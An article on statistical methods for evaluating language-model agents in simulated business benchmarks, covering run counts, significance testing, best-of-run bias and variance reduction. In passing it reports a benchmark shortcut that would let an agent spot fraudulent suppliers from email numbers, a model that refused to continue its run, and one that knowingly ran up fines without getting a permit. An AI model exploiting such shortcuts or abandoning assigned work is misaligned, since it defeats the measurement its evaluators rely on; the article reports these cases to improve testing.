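E-Commerce Bench contains an accidental shortcut. Each supplier's email address ends in an identification number, and within every product category the honest suppliers have lower numbers than the fraudulent ones. An agent that detected this pattern could avoid the fraudulent suppliers without sending a message. Fan and colleagues disclose this flaw. They also gave the promotions invented names so that a model could not use information from its training about China's real shopping festivals.

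Most of the benchmark's authors work on Alibaba's Qwen team, whose Qwen3.8-Max-Preview ranked first among the open-weight models. Nothing in the results suggests that the team tuned the model to the benchmark, but outsiders could trust the ranking more easily if the models were tested in simulated worlds that no developer had seen.

Changing the seed would not be enough to create such worlds here, because it would affect details such as the rounding of sales but not the suppliers, products, storms and promotions, which come from fixed files. A useful set of worlds has to vary the things an agent could memorise, including the dates of events and which suppliers cheat. How widely the worlds should vary depends on what the test is for, because an average over mild years is weak evidence of how an agent would cope with a bad one.

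The tester can then publish some worlds for developers to practise on and keep others secret for scoring. The secret worlds should come from the same generator, and the tester should run them only after the agent's model, instructions and tools are final. If an agent earns clearly more in the published worlds, while a fixed rule earns about the same in both sets, the agent's extra earnings probably come from knowing the published worlds.

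## How many runs a comparison needs

After choosing good worlds, a tester must decide how many runs to do. Andon Labs' September 2026 leaderboard for Vending-Bench 2 lists GPT-6 Astra first with $15,515 ± $1,074, Claude Opus 5 second with $11,182 ± $2,094 and Claude Opus 4.7 third with $10,937 ± $1,181. Each figure is an average of five runs.

Andon Labs does not explain what the ± means. It could be the standard deviation of the individual runs or the standard error of their average. With five runs, the standard deviation is √5, or about 2.2, times the standard error, so how convincing a lead looks depends on which one is meant.

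| Comparison | Gap | Gap in standard errors, if ± is a standard error | Gap in standard errors, if ± is a standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 (2nd) over Opus 4.7 (3rd) | $245 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Astra (1st) over Opus 5 (2nd) | $4,333 | 1.8 | 4.1 |
| Opus 5 (2nd) over GPT-5.6 Terra (10th) | $3,839 | 1.8 | 4.0 |

These results don't show whether Opus 5 or Opus 4.7 is better, whatever the ± means. How strongly they favor Astra over Opus 5 depends on that meaning. Two equally good models would show a gap as large as Astra's lead about one time in nine if the ± is a standard error, but only one time in 160 if it is a standard deviation.

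The figures seem more likely to be standard errors. Epoch AI's *Blueprint-Bench 2*, which republishes scores from another Andon Labs leaderboard, includes a standard error with each raw score. The size of the figures also suggests this. The standard deviation of a typical top-ten model's single runs would be about 30% of its average if the figures are standard errors, and about 13% if they are standard deviations. In E-Commerce Bench, where the world hardly varies, it was 22% for GPT-5.6 Sol and more than 40% for several other models. The two economies differ, so this comparison is only a hint.

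A leaderboard could explain its columns in a short note, as Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive* does for coding agents. It reports that Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved 40% of 30 tasks, with an expected range of 24% to 56% at the 5% significance level, and that a full run cost $1,575.

### Calculating the number of runs

The tester first has to choose the smallest difference worth detecting. By convention, the test should have a 5% chance of declaring a difference between two equal agents and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size. The second figure is the test's *power*.

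To pass at the 5% level, the measured gap must exceed 1.96 standard errors. A real gap of exactly that size would pass only half the time, because luck shrinks the measured gap as often as it enlarges it. An 80% chance of passing requires a real gap 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. With *n* runs per model, the standard error of the gap is the standard deviation of single runs times √(2/*n*). Setting the difference equal to 2.80 of these and solving for *n* gives

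runs per model = 15.7 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

With a standard deviation of $2,000, detecting a $1,000 difference takes 15.7 × 2², or 63 runs of each model. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many. A Vending-Bench 2 agent writes 60 to 100 million tokens in a simulated year, according to Andon Labs, so the bill grows quickly:

| Difference to detect | Runs per model | Cost with GPT-6 Sol ($104 a run) | Cost with GPT-6 Astra ($810 a run) |
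|---|---|---|---|
| $4,000 | 4 | $416 | $3,240 |
| $2,000 | 16 | $1,664 | $12,960 |
| $1,000 | 63 | $6,552 | $51,030 |
| $500 | 252 | $26,208 | $204,120 |

The formula slightly underestimates the number of runs when that number is very small, so the top row needs five or six. The usual five runs can therefore reliably detect a difference of about $4,000 in this example, but not one much smaller. Andon Labs' trend line for the best models rises by $822 a month, so $4,000 is almost five months of progress.

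Confirming the $245 gap between Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 would take about 3,800 runs of each, if the ± figures are standard errors. Treating the two as equal and choosing the cheaper one would make more sense.

The formula also needs a standard deviation, which is hard to estimate from a few trial runs. If the estimate from five runs is $2,000, the true figure could be anywhere from about $1,200 to $5,700, and detecting a $1,000 difference could take from 23 to about 520 runs. A tester can reduce this uncertainty by pooling estimates from several similar models, or allow for it by planning for a standard deviation somewhat larger than the estimate.

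Running both agents in the same worlds can reduce the number of runs needed. With the correlation of 0.36 from the earlier example, about 40 runs would be enough instead of 63.

### What three to ten runs can show

Few testers will pay for 63 runs of every model, so they need methods that remain valid with far fewer. For example, the two shopkeeping agents described earlier each ran the year three times. Agent A finished with $9,000, $3,500 and $5,000, an average of $5,833. Agent B finished with $6,000, $6,400 and $5,800, an average of $6,067.

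A *t interval* is the average plus or minus a multiple of its standard error. For a 95% interval, the multiple is 1.96 with many runs. A few runs often land close together by luck, which makes the standard deviation too small, so the multiple rises to 2.26 for ten runs, 2.78 for five and 4.30 for three. B's interval is about $5,300 to $6,800. A's is −$1,200 to $12,900, and its lower end is impossible if a shop must close when its money runs out.

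Final balances often have a long upper tail, which makes a t interval unreliable. Taking logarithms usually makes the balances more symmetrical. For A, calculating the interval on the logarithms and converting back to dollars gives $1,650 to $17,700, around a geometric mean of $5,400. This interval cannot go below zero, but it describes A's typical balance, not its arithmetic mean. The tester also has to report any bankrupt runs separately.

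A *permutation test* compares two agents without assuming that their balances follow a bell curve. If A and B were equally likely to produce any given balance, any three of the six balances could equally well have been A's. The tester divides the six balances into two groups of three in all 20 possible ways and counts how many give a gap between the averages at least as large as the real one. Here all 20 do, because the real gap, $233, is the smallest these balances can produce. The averages therefore give no reason to prefer either agent.

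This test cannot reach the 5% level with three runs per agent. Even if all of B's balances were higher than all of A's, 2 of the 20 possible divisions would give a gap that large, one in each direction, which is 10%. With four runs each, the lowest possible figure is 2 in 70, or about 3%. If the agents share worlds, the tester instead swaps their two balances within each world. Five worlds allow 32 combinations of swaps, so the lowest possible figure is 2 in 32, or about 6%. At least six worlds are needed to get below 5%.

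The *bootstrap* is a popular alternative, but its intervals are too narrow with so few runs. A computer draws a new sample of the same size from the observed balances, allowing repeats, and calculates its average. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the averages form the interval.

With A's three runs, the computer draws the $3,500 balance all three times in 1 sample out of 27, or 3.7%. The same is true of the $9,000 balance. Because 3.7% is more than the 2.5% that the method cuts off at each end, the "95% interval" runs from the worst balance to the best. If an agent's balances fall symmetrically around its true average, three runs will all land on the same side of that average a quarter of the time, so the interval contains it only 75% of the time. For balances that follow a bell curve, the bootstrap interval contains the true average about 85% of the time with five runs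 and 90% with ten.

The bootstrap also can't include anything worse than the worst run so far. This matters most for bankruptcy, because an agent that has never gone bankrupt in a test may still do so often. If the true bankruptcy rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no bankruptcies in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that the results cannot rule out:

| Runs without a bankruptcy | True rate could still be as high as |
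|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |

Fourteen of the 18 models in E-Commerce Bench did not go bankrupt in any of their five runs. For any one of them, that record is compatible with an underlying bankruptcy rate of almost half. Differences in bankruptcy counts are just as uncertain. GPT-5.5 went bankrupt in two of its five runs and Claude Fable 5 in none. If the two models had the same underlying rate, and two of their ten combined runs ended in bankruptcy, both bankruptcies would belong to the same model 44% of the time.

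### When three runs happen to agree

Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, measured how uncertain results are when they come from only a few runs. They used eight learning methods to train simulated robots on eight tasks, such as pushing a block to a target or walking under a low ceiling. They trained each method on each task 20 times, with different seeds, and calculated how wide the 95% interval would have been with fewer runs.

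On average, the interval extended about 90% of the mean score to either side with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. Adding seeds beyond five narrowed it much less. On two of the tasks, though, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three scores happened to be close together and the full set of 20 varied much more. A tester who stopped at three could not have detected this from the interval.

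With 20 seeds, the interval on the hardest tasks was still about 30% of the mean, because training occasionally produced a robot that had learned nothing useful. Tomilin and colleagues chose ten seeds for their main results.

These percentages do not apply to simulated businesses, since each seed meant training a new robot from scratch. But a few runs can probably miss occasional failures there too, such as bankruptcy. An agent that goes bankrupt in one run out of ten has a 73% chance of surviving three runs in a row, which would make its results look more consistent than they are.

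### Comparing many models and stopping early

The Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard lists 63 models, which make 1,953 pairs. If all 63 were equally good, testing every pair at the 5% level would find a statistically significant difference in about 98 of them. The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. For the 45 pairs in the top ten, each pair is tested at the 0.11% level, which raises the 15.7 in the formula to 33.7. Detecting a $1,000 difference with a $2,000 standard deviation then takes 135 runs per model instead of 63.

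Deciding in advance which comparisons matter saves money. A developer who only wants to know whether a new model beats the current leader makes one comparison and needs no correction for multiple comparisons.

The top model in a long list has usually had some good luck. If ten equally good models each had a standard error of $1,000, the highest of their averages would be about $1,540 too high, on average. To remove this bias, a tester can rerun the winner and estimate its performance from the new results alone.

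Ranks also imply more certainty than the results justify. If the ± figures are standard errors, Opus 5 in second place is not clearly better than GPT-5.6 Terra in tenth. Opus 4.7, in third place, is more clearly ahead of Terra, by 2.9 standard errors, because its results vary less than Opus 5's. Grouping models whose results are not clearly different would be more accurate than numbering them from 1 to 10.

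Testers can also mislead themselves by checking the results as they come in and stopping once a difference looks significant. Every check is another chance for a false alarm. Testing at the 5% level at five evenly spaced points raises the overall chance of a false alarm to about 14%, and testing at ten points raises it to 19%. Adding a few runs only when the agent they favour is losing has a similar effect.

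The simplest protection against false alarms is to fix the number of runs beforehand. A tester who wants to be able to stop early can plan five checks and require significance at the 1.6% level each time, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%. Stopping early because a comparison looks hopeless cannot create false alarms, but it may miss a real difference.

### CEO-Bench

CEO-Bench, the startup simulation mentioned earlier, takes its headline results from each model's best run, which favors luck even more than stopping a run at a lucky moment. The agent manages NovaMind, a fictional software subscription company. It starts with $1 million and no customers, and aims to have as much cash as possible after 500 days. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital in a 500-day startup* describes the agent running the company by writing Python code, with 34 tools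 and a database of 19 tables. The agent sets prices, buys advertising, pays for development and support, and negotiates contracts with large customers.

The agent has to infer how satisfied the market's 26 customer groups are, and how much they would pay, from cancellations, support requests and posts on a simulated social network. Spending on advertising or research reduces its cash at once, but revenue arrives only on billing days. Competitors keep raising the quality that customers expect, and the wider economy goes through booms and slumps. The harness clears the agent's history at the start of each simulated week, so the agent has to use a memory file to keep information from one week to the next.

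The designers ran each model three times, always on seed 42. They reported the surviving run with the most cash, or the run that lasted longest if all three went bankrupt. Claude Fable 5 came first with $12.6 million. Its cash had fallen to $626,000 by day 30 because it invested heavily at the start. GPT-5.6 Sol came second with $11.3 million, despite going bankrupt in its other two runs. Claude Opus 4.8 was the only other model to finish above $1 million.

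None of them beat a simple program that made $15.8 million without using a language model. The program keeps its prices fixed and sells to a single group of customers. It spends $6,000 a day improving the product for that group and $750 a day advertising to it, and adjusts its server capacity each week to match recent use.

That comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents. The designers tried 24 versions of the program on seed 42 and reported the best, so its score is also a selected maximum, and the program might do much worse on another seed. The program also looks up the most effective advertising channel in the simulator's table, while the agents have to infer it from their sales records.

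The designers estimate the highest achievable balance at roughly $2.2 billion. They added up the revenue from serving every customer in all 26 groups at the highest prices they would accept, and subtracted the costs. They then multiplied the remaining $4.5 billion by 0.49 to allow for delays, difficult negotiations and lost customers. Fable's best run reached 0.6% of this estimate, and nobody has demonstrated a strategy that comes close.

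Press coverage gives different standings because it predates the designers' revised results. The Decoder lists Fable 5 with $47.15 million, Opus 4.8 with $27.8 million and GPT-5.5 with $21.3 million, all above the program's $15.8 million. In the current version, GPT-5.5's best complete run ends with $33,000. All three models fell sharply while the program's result stayed the same, so a change in the agents' setup is a more likely explanation than luck alone. Whatever the cause, scores from the two versions are not comparable.

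The Decoder also reports that one of Fable's three earlier runs ended because the model refused to continue, and that Opus 4.8 handled some of the requests in the other two. The $47.15 million result therefore came partly from Opus 4.8, and there were only two complete Fable runs to choose from.

### What the best of three runs measures

Picking the best of several runs raises every agent's score, but it raises an erratic agent's score more. If results follow a bell curve, the best of three runs averages 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, the best of five 1.16, and the best of ten 1.54.

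Suppose one agent averages $5 million with a standard deviation of $1 million, and another averages $4 million with a standard deviation of $3 million. The best of three runs will average about $5.8 million for the steadier agent and $6.5 million for the erratic one. Comparing best runs therefore tends to favor the erratic agent, although it usually makes less money.

GPT-5.6 Sol's results are more extreme. It made $11.3 million in one run and went bankrupt in the other two, so its median result was bankruptcy and its average was $3.8 million, counting bankruptcies as zero. If it really does make $11.3 million a third of the time and fails otherwise, it has a 70% chance of at least one success in three runs. A competitor that made $7 million every time would earn almost twice as much on average, but Sol would usually win if each were scored on its best of three runs. Sol's real failure rate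 is very uncertain, however, since two bankruptcies in three runs are compatible with anything from 9% to 99%.

Explanations based on best runs need similar care. The Decoder lists several habits associated with success in the earlier results, including accurate cash forecasts, quick reactions to competitors and frequent use of the word "if" in plans. The designers drew most of this evidence from each model's best run. GPT-5.5, one of the two models they held up as examples, went bankrupt in two of its three runs. If it planned just as carefully in those two, planning alone doesn't explain its success in the third.

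A best run proves that a model can reach a given result in a given world, and it may contain strategies worth copying. It is also a fair measure for tasks where the user can make several attempts and keep the best, such as writing a program that must pass a fixed set of checks. But a business owner cannot repeat a year and keep the most profitable version. An investor could fund three startups at once, but would have to pay for all of them, so the return would depend on the average of the three. Three companies with Sol's results would have turned $3 million into $11.3 million.

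Testers who report best runs should publish all the other runs alongside them and use the same number of attempts for every model. If one model has ten runs and another has three, the tester can take every possible group of three from the ten, note the best result in each group, and average those results. This uses all ten runs without giving the first model an advantage from its extra attempts.

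## Getting more evidence out of each run

A tester who can't do the 63 runs per agent in the earlier example can manage with fewer by measuring more than the final balance in each run. The options are to subtract the effect of luck that the simulator has recorded, restart agents from saved positions, and score the decisions that agents make.

### Subtracting measurable luck

Suppose a simulator randomly decides how many people walk past a vending machine each day, and the expected total for the year is 36,500. An agent whose year brings 38,000 people has had 1,500 extra chances to sell something. The tester can remove this luck from its final balance:

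adjusted score = score − *b* × (luck measure − its expected value)

Statisticians call a luck measure used in this way a *control variate*. Here it is the number of passers-by, and *b* is what each extra one is worth in dollars. The part in brackets averages zero over many worlds, so for any *b* chosen in advance the agent's average stays the same. Only the spread changes:

variance of the adjusted score = variance of the score + *b*² × variance of the luck − 2*b* × covariance of the two

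The spread is smallest when *b* equals the covariance of score and luck (a measure of how much they rise and fall together) divided by the variance of the luck. This leaves 1 − *r*² of the original variance, where *r* is the correlation between score and luck. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) gives the same formulas for testing game-playing agents.

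Suppose final balances have a standard deviation of $5,000, the yearly number of passers-by has a standard deviation of 2,000, and the correlation between them is 0.6. The best *b* is then 0.6 × 5,000 ÷ 2,000, or $1.50 per person. Agent A finished with $9,000 in the busy year described above, so its adjusted score is 9,000 − 1.50 × 1,500 = $6,750. Agent B finished with $6,000 in a year with 35,500 passers-by, 1,000 below average, so its adjusted score is 6,000 + 1.50 × 1,000 = $7,500, which is higher than A's.

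The adjustment leaves 64% of the variance, so 64 runs give as much information as 100 did without it. A correlation of 0.3 would save only 9% of the runs, and a correlation of 0.9 would save 81%. The number of passers-by doesn't reflect the agent's own inconsistency, so in the earlier example, where world luck made up 36% of the variance, the correlation could not exceed 0.6 even if the measure covered every random event in the economy.

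Estimating *b* from the same few runs loses much of the gain. With five runs and bell-shaped results, it raises the remaining variance from 64% to 96%. The tester can instead estimate *b* by running a fixed rule through hundreds of other worlds. The best *b* for the agent may differ from this estimate, but an imperfect value can still help. In this example, half the best value still removes 27% of the variance, while twice the best value removes none and anything larger increases it.

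A control variate adds little when two agents run in the same worlds, because comparing them already removes the luck they share. It helps more when a tester compares a new agent with old results from different worlds.

The luck measure must not depend on the agent's choices. The tester should count passersby rather than buyers, because an agent with good prices and full shelves will attract more buyers. If good management brought in 3,000 extra buyers, adjusting for buyers at $1.50 each would wrongly subtract $4,500 from the agent's score. Counting failures among the agent's own suppliers would cause a similar problem, since a careful agent avoids unreliable suppliers. The tester could instead count failures among all suppliers in the market, but that would be a poor measure of luck for an agent that bought from only two of them.

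### AIVAT

Poker researchers have a way to use random events that happen only because of a player's choices. They needed one because luck can hide even large differences in skill. In a 2015 match, four professionals played 80,000 hands over seven days against a program called Claudico. The program lost by a margin that professionals consider huge, but the result was only borderline statistically significant.

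Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *AIVAT*, described a method that works as follows:

1. Before the test, choose a *value function*, a rule that estimates the final result from any position in the game.
2. At each chance event, such as the deal of a card, work out the estimated value of every possible outcome and average them by probability.
3. Subtract the estimated value of what actually happened and add that average.
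4. Do the same for each decision of any player whose strategy is known, since the tester then knows how likely each action was.
5. Add all these corrections to the final result.

In poker, the method can also average over all the hands a player might have held, if the tester knows that player's strategy. This works because an opponent can't see the player's hidden cards and would have acted the same whatever they were.

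Suppose an agent running a simulated shop orders cola, and the delivery has an 80% chance of taking two days and a 20% chance of taking ten. The value function estimates that the agent will finish the year with $6,000 after a quick delivery and $5,000 after a slow one, for an average of $5,800 weighted by those chances. The tester therefore adds $800 to the agent's score if the delivery is slow and subtracts $200 if it is quick. These corrections average zero, because 0.8 × 200 equals 0.2 × 800. They adjust for the delivery time, which the agent did not choose, and not for its decision to place the order.

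The corrections would average zero even if the value function were absurd. Suppose it estimated $100,000 after a quick delivery and $0 after a slow one. The tester would then subtract $20,000 after a quick delivery and add $80,000 after a slow one. Single scores would be far noisier, but their long-run average would be right. Burch and colleagues prove that the average stays right for any fixed value function, so an agent cannot raise its expected score by exploiting the estimates.

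The value function has to be fixed before anyone sees the results. Kim and Sandholm showed why, using 10,000 hands that the poker program Pluribus played against human professionals. By tuning the value function on those same hands, they made all 14 players appear to win by more than 20 times what poker players consider an immense margin, even though one player's winnings are the others' losses. With other tunings, they could "prove" that any given player had won or that the same player had lost.

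The savings depend on how much the tester knows. Burch and colleagues measured them over a million hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em:

| What the tester uses | Standard deviation per hand | Hands needed |
|---|---|---|
| Final result only | 25.96 chips | 100% |
| Chance events | 21.29 chips | 67% |
| Chance events and one player's strategy (AIVAT) | 8.10 chips | 10% |

In a much smaller poker game with an almost perfect value function, the standard deviation fell by 99.8%. It fell by between 48% and 75% when one player bet at random and the value function fitted badly.

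AIVAT already works for language models that play poker. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) had each model play 5,000 hands against their own poker program. They know that program's strategy, so they don't need to know how likely the language model was to choose each action. The hands cost $1,915 for GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting. Provost and colleagues say AIVAT cuts the number of hands needed by a factor of ten, while *PokerSkill* (2026) gives a factor of thirty for the same system. At a factor of ten, equally precise results without AIVAT would have cost about $19,000. *AV-AIVAT* (2026) adds a stopping rule that stays valid however often the tester checks the results, and reports a combined 74-fold saving.

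Provost and colleagues reset both players' chips before every hand, so luck in one hand has no effect on the next. In a simulated business, luck carries over, and the value function has to estimate how a late delivery in June will affect the balance in December. Running copies of the saved position to the end of the year under a fixed decision rule can provide such estimates. The simulator must also record every random draw and the probabilities of the alternatives. This is easy for scripted suppliers and competitors, but a supplier played by a language model can reply in countless ways, and nobody has a list of their probabilities.

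A simulated economy is unlikely to allow a tenfold reduction in runs. In poker, most of the reduction came from knowing one player's strategy, but in a simulated business the agent under test is often the main source of luck. Removing all the world luck in the example above would cut the number of runs by 36%, close to the 33% reduction in poker from correcting for chance events alone. On the Pluribus hands, that correction lowered the standard error only from 88 to 85, while full AIVAT lowered it to 25. In E-Commerce Bench, where nearly all the variation comes from the model, the reduction would be close to zero.

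Repeating a single decision can also reduce some of the model luck. The tester saves the simulation just before an important choice, such as the agent's first big order, and has the agent make that choice 20 more times. The tester then uses the average estimated value of the repeats in place of the expectation in step 3, and the corrections still average zero. Repeating one decision 20 times takes far less compute than simulating 20 years.

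### Restarting from saved states

A saved state also allows the tester to give several agents exactly the same position. Suppose that agent A's position on day 60 leads to an average of $9,000 when A continues from it several times, and that B's position leads to $6,000 when B continues. The tester now lets each agent take over the other's shop as well, with the same seeds for the remaining ten months:

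| Position on day 60 | A runs the rest of the year | B runs the rest of the year |
|---|---|---|
| A's position | $9,000 | $8,000 |
| B's position | $6,600 | $6,000 |

Continuing from A's day-60 position, A makes $1,000 more than B. From B's position it makes $600 more, so the average difference is $800. Starting from A's position instead of B's adds $2,400 when A continues the run and $2,000 when B does, an average of $2,200. About a quarter of the $3,000 gap therefore comes from how well the agents ran the last ten months, and the rest comes from their positions on day 60. The split is approximate because A makes better use of a good position than B does.

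In *Reach or Solve?*, Liu and Qian (2026) ran a test of this kind on simulated household tasks, such as cooking meat and putting it on a table. They compared two versions of a small model, one trained by imitation and one trained further by trial and error. One version worked until the task was two actions from completion, and then either the same version continued or the other took over.

| Who starts | Imitation version finishes | Further-trained version finishes |
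|---|---|---|
| Imitation version | 5.8% succeed | 12.5% succeed |
| Further-trained version | 48.3% succeed | 79.2% succeed |

Further training improved both stages of the task. The imitation version reached the handover point in only 13% of attempts, against 83% for the further-trained version. When both versions continued from exact copies of the same 115 positions, the imitation version completed 57% and the further-trained version 96%. Using the further-trained version for the second stage added about 7 percentage points to the completion rate when the imitation version had started the task and 31 when the further-trained version had, mainly because the imitation version reached the handover point so much less often.

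Liu and Qian also warn against comparing agents only on the positions they reach by themselves, because an agent that gets far only in easy tasks will look good at finishing tasks. Comparing how fast surviving shops grew in the second half of the year would be misleading for the same reason, since an agent that goes bankrupt in every hard world would be judged only on easy ones.

To measure what a piece of luck is worth, the tester can start the same agent from a lucky and an unlucky position. The best way is to save the run just before a random event and continue it from there with each outcome. For example, a supplier might accept the agent's offer in one branch and refuse it in the other. If the agent averages $7,000 when the supplier accepts and $6,200 when it refuses, the supplier's answer was worth $800. Changing the bank balance by hand is quicker, but the agent's own notes would then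 contradict its accounts.

Position swaps cannot show whether A's better position on day 60 came from luck or from early skill. Rerunning the first 60 days several times would show whether A usually gets that far ahead, and each rerun would cost about a sixth as much as a full run. The swaps save little money because each one still has to run the remaining ten months. They are worth paying for when the tester wants to know why two agents differ.

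An agent that takes over another's books also lacks the memory of how the business got there. Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, measured the effect of such handovers in software repair, using a weaker and a stronger model from each of two developers. The figures show how much of the gap between the two models' success rates the combination made up:

| Handover | Full record of earlier work | Edited files only |
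|---|---|---|
| Weaker to stronger Claude | 47% | 64% |
| Weaker to stronger GPT | 36% | 84% |
| Stronger to weaker Claude | 50% | 28% |
| Stronger to weaker GPT | 79% | 53% |

The strong models did better without the weak models' notes, while the weak models did better with the strong models' notes. What a tester hands over can therefore change how skilled an agent appears. *New Model, Old Habits* (2026) suggests two possible causes: the record may contain the earlier model's mistakes, and the new model may copy the earlier one's habits. A reasonable compromise is to give every agent, including the one that created the position, the same accounts and a standard handover note. All four results in the table for A and B would then come from agents taking over a shop.

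The continuations have to run live, even though it would be cheaper to show the new agent each day of the old run and score what it would have done. The new agent's choices would soon have led to different situations. *The Replay Gap* (2026) found that 74% to 77% of runs diverged at the first action after an early change of model, compared with 6% to 35% when the model stayed the same. Scoring the new model against the old record would have judged 92% to 97% of its later decisions in situations that never arose in its own run.

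### Scoring decisions in Business Arena

*Business Arena* records more of what agents do than most benchmarks do. Its agents buy from suppliers and sell to businesses in several countries. They must infer where demand is strong from search trends, festival calendars, competitors' offers and their own sales. They need permits to sell certain goods, and some of the market news they read is false.

Testers know the true demand in the simulator, so they can check which opportunities existed and whether an agent could have found them. A program that used only public information ranked the combinations of country and product almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.97. It picked the best country for a product category 93% of the time, compared with 13% without that information. An agent that sends its goods to the wrong country therefore usually had enough evidence available to choose a better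 one.

For each agent, the benchmark reports 14 measures of how it ran the shop and traces gains and losses to individual actions. In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash included Brazilian delivery costs in the price of one product and earned a margin of 31.5%. It underestimated delivery costs for another product and lost 37% on an order, but the final balance combines the two results and doesn't show them separately.

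Such records can show why an agent failed, which the final balance cannot. DeepSeek V4 Pro lost an average of $39,200 of its $80,000, and it paid an average of $39,650 in fines for selling without permits, so the fines account for the entire loss. The balance alone would have suggested poor trading. Its developer would learn more from these records than from the final balances of ten more runs. In one run, the model acknowledged that a permit was missing, never applied for it, and ran up $80,000 in fines.

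The case for ranking agents by money alone is that the owner receives money, and nobody has to decide which habits are good. Gemini 3.1 Pro finished first with high prices and 66% of its stock sold, while GPT-5.6 Sol finished second with lower prices and 94% sold. Ranking by the share of stock sold would have put Claude Opus 4.6 first, with 95%, although it finished with less than half as much money as Gemini. Developers can also train an agent to do well on a score for its decisions without making it any better at business.

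The published averages for the 15 models show which measures follow the money. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that a measure puts the models in exactly the same order as their final balances:

| Measure | Rank correlation with final balance |
|---|---|
| Share of capital put to use | 0.9 |
| Low fines | 0.9 |
| Profit margin per order | 0.9 |
| How often the agent checks for market changes | 0.7 |
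| Share of stock sold | 0.6 |
| Accurate answers to customers | 0.2 |
| Share of answered inquiries that lead to a sale | −0.2 |

The three highest correlations are weaker evidence than they seem because the measures overlap with the outcome. Fines come straight out of the balance, and margins are part of profit. An agent can put more than 100% of its starting capital to use only by making sales and reinvesting the proceeds, so that measure partly reflects success. Checking for market changes is more clearly a habit than a result, and its correlation is still fairly high. Customer service has little connection with the ranking, probably because it brings in little money. In tests with scripted strategies, giving customers tailored answers added about $3,900 compared with ignoring them, while choosing products from evidence added about $64,000 compared with buying the cheapest ones.

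Tracing money back to actions does not remove luck either. Suppose the public evidence gives a rumored surge in demand a 70% chance of being real, and an agent buys stock that will earn $1,000 if it is and lose $500 if it isn't. The expected gain is $550, so buying was right. If the rumor turns out to be false, Business Arena will attribute a $500 loss to the purchase. A fairer decision score would be $550 in both cases, and a simulator can calculate it because it contains the probabilities. (Some tests of trading agents compare each purchase with randomly chosen stocks for a similar reason.)

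Judging decisions by their immediate results is risky too. *Business Arena* describes an experiment that split Qwen 3.8 Max's run into several copies and kept only the two most promising shops at each round of selection. The final balance was $108,878 with selection every five days and $93,111 with selection every day. The designers conclude that the shop that looks best after one day often doesn't end up best. That is plausible, since stock takes time to arrive and sell. But they ran each version only once, and Qwen's ordinary runs had a standard deviation of about $51,000, so the difference could easily be luck.

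### Whether decision scores predict money in new worlds

Decision scores should be less noisy than balances, because one run contains many decisions. In one run, GLM 5.2 answered 31 customers and sold to 81% of them. If the customers were independent, that rate would have a standard error of 7 percentage points. But a precise score is useful only if it measures the right thing, and one calculation can account for both precision and validity.

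According to Business Arena, lasting differences between models account for 63% of the variance in balances from single runs. The correlation between one run's balance and a model's long-run average balance is the square root of that share, or 0.79. For a decision score, the tester multiplies the square root of the corresponding share by the correlation between long-run decision scores and long-run balances. If lasting differences account for 90% of the variance in decision scores and that correlation is 0.9, the result is 0.85, so one run's decision score would predict the long-run balance better than one run's balance would. If the correlation is only 0.6, the result is 0.57. Averaging the balance over five runs raises its correlation with the long-run average to 0.94, which a decision score from one run can hardly beat.

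These figures apply to a single world. To check whether a decision score is useful more generally, a tester can settle its formula in practice worlds, score all the agents in a second set of worlds, and see how well the scores predict balances in a third. The tester should also check how well balances in the second set predict balances in the third. If they predict them as well as the scores do, the decision score adds nothing to the ranking.

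Business Arena's leaderboard can't provide this test because all 150 runs took place in one world. Business Arena calls performance in other worlds "a separate question", but it does include runs of scripted strategies in ten worlds, which show whether particular habits tend to make money. In all ten, chasing misleading signals after unexpected events earned less than ignoring the events. But a strategy that took account of supplier relationships averaged $104,904, slightly less than the $105,382 average for one that didn't. A decision score that gave points for cultivating suppliers would have rewarded a habit with no visible benefit.

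In a small test across three worlds, *KiranaBench* scores four models on profit and on seven other measures, such as whether they report sales correctly and treat customers fairly. The seven measures separate the two models that kept the shop running, Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4, from the two that failed. Among the failures, LFM2.5 did worse than gpt-oss on five of the seven but lost less money in every world. On most of the later days, LFM2.5 closed the shop as soon as it opened, while gpt-oss kept ordering goods it couldn't sell. Profit in any one world would have predicted the order of these two in the other worlds, but most of the seven measures would have predicted the wrong order.

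Profit did not separate the top two models, Gemma and Qwen. Gemma earned 37,226 rupees in one world and lost 40,762 in another, and it beat Qwen in only one of the three worlds. The two models also tied on accurate sales reports and correct credit decisions, the two measures that don't depend on the shop's accounts. According to its developer, LFM2.5 scored highest of the four models on a separate test of tool use in telephone support, so doing well on short tasks did not predict how well a model would run a shop for a month.

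On this evidence, testers should rank agents by how much money they end up with and use decision scores to find out what went wrong. Fan and colleagues do roughly this in E-Commerce Bench, ranking agents by final assets and reporting six other measures alongside. A decision score could count towards the ranking once it has predicted balances in worlds not used to design it.

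## Trading on real markets, where each day happens once

Testers can't rerun a real market under different conditions, as they can a simulation. Every agent that traded US stocks in 2026 met the same rally and the same sell-off in March, and nobody can find out how it would have done if the market had moved differently. Running each model many times averages out the luck in the model's own choices, but not the luck of the period. The same problem arises when every run of a simulated shop uses the same seed.

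When prices rise, an agent can look skilled just because it holds the asset. *When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent Market Arena, which tests agents on live prices. Four harnesses, each run with five language models, traded shares in Tesla and the drug company BioMarin, as well as Bitcoin and Ether, for two months in 2025. The best agent gained 40.83% on Tesla, but buying the stock on the first day and holding it would have returned 46.88%.

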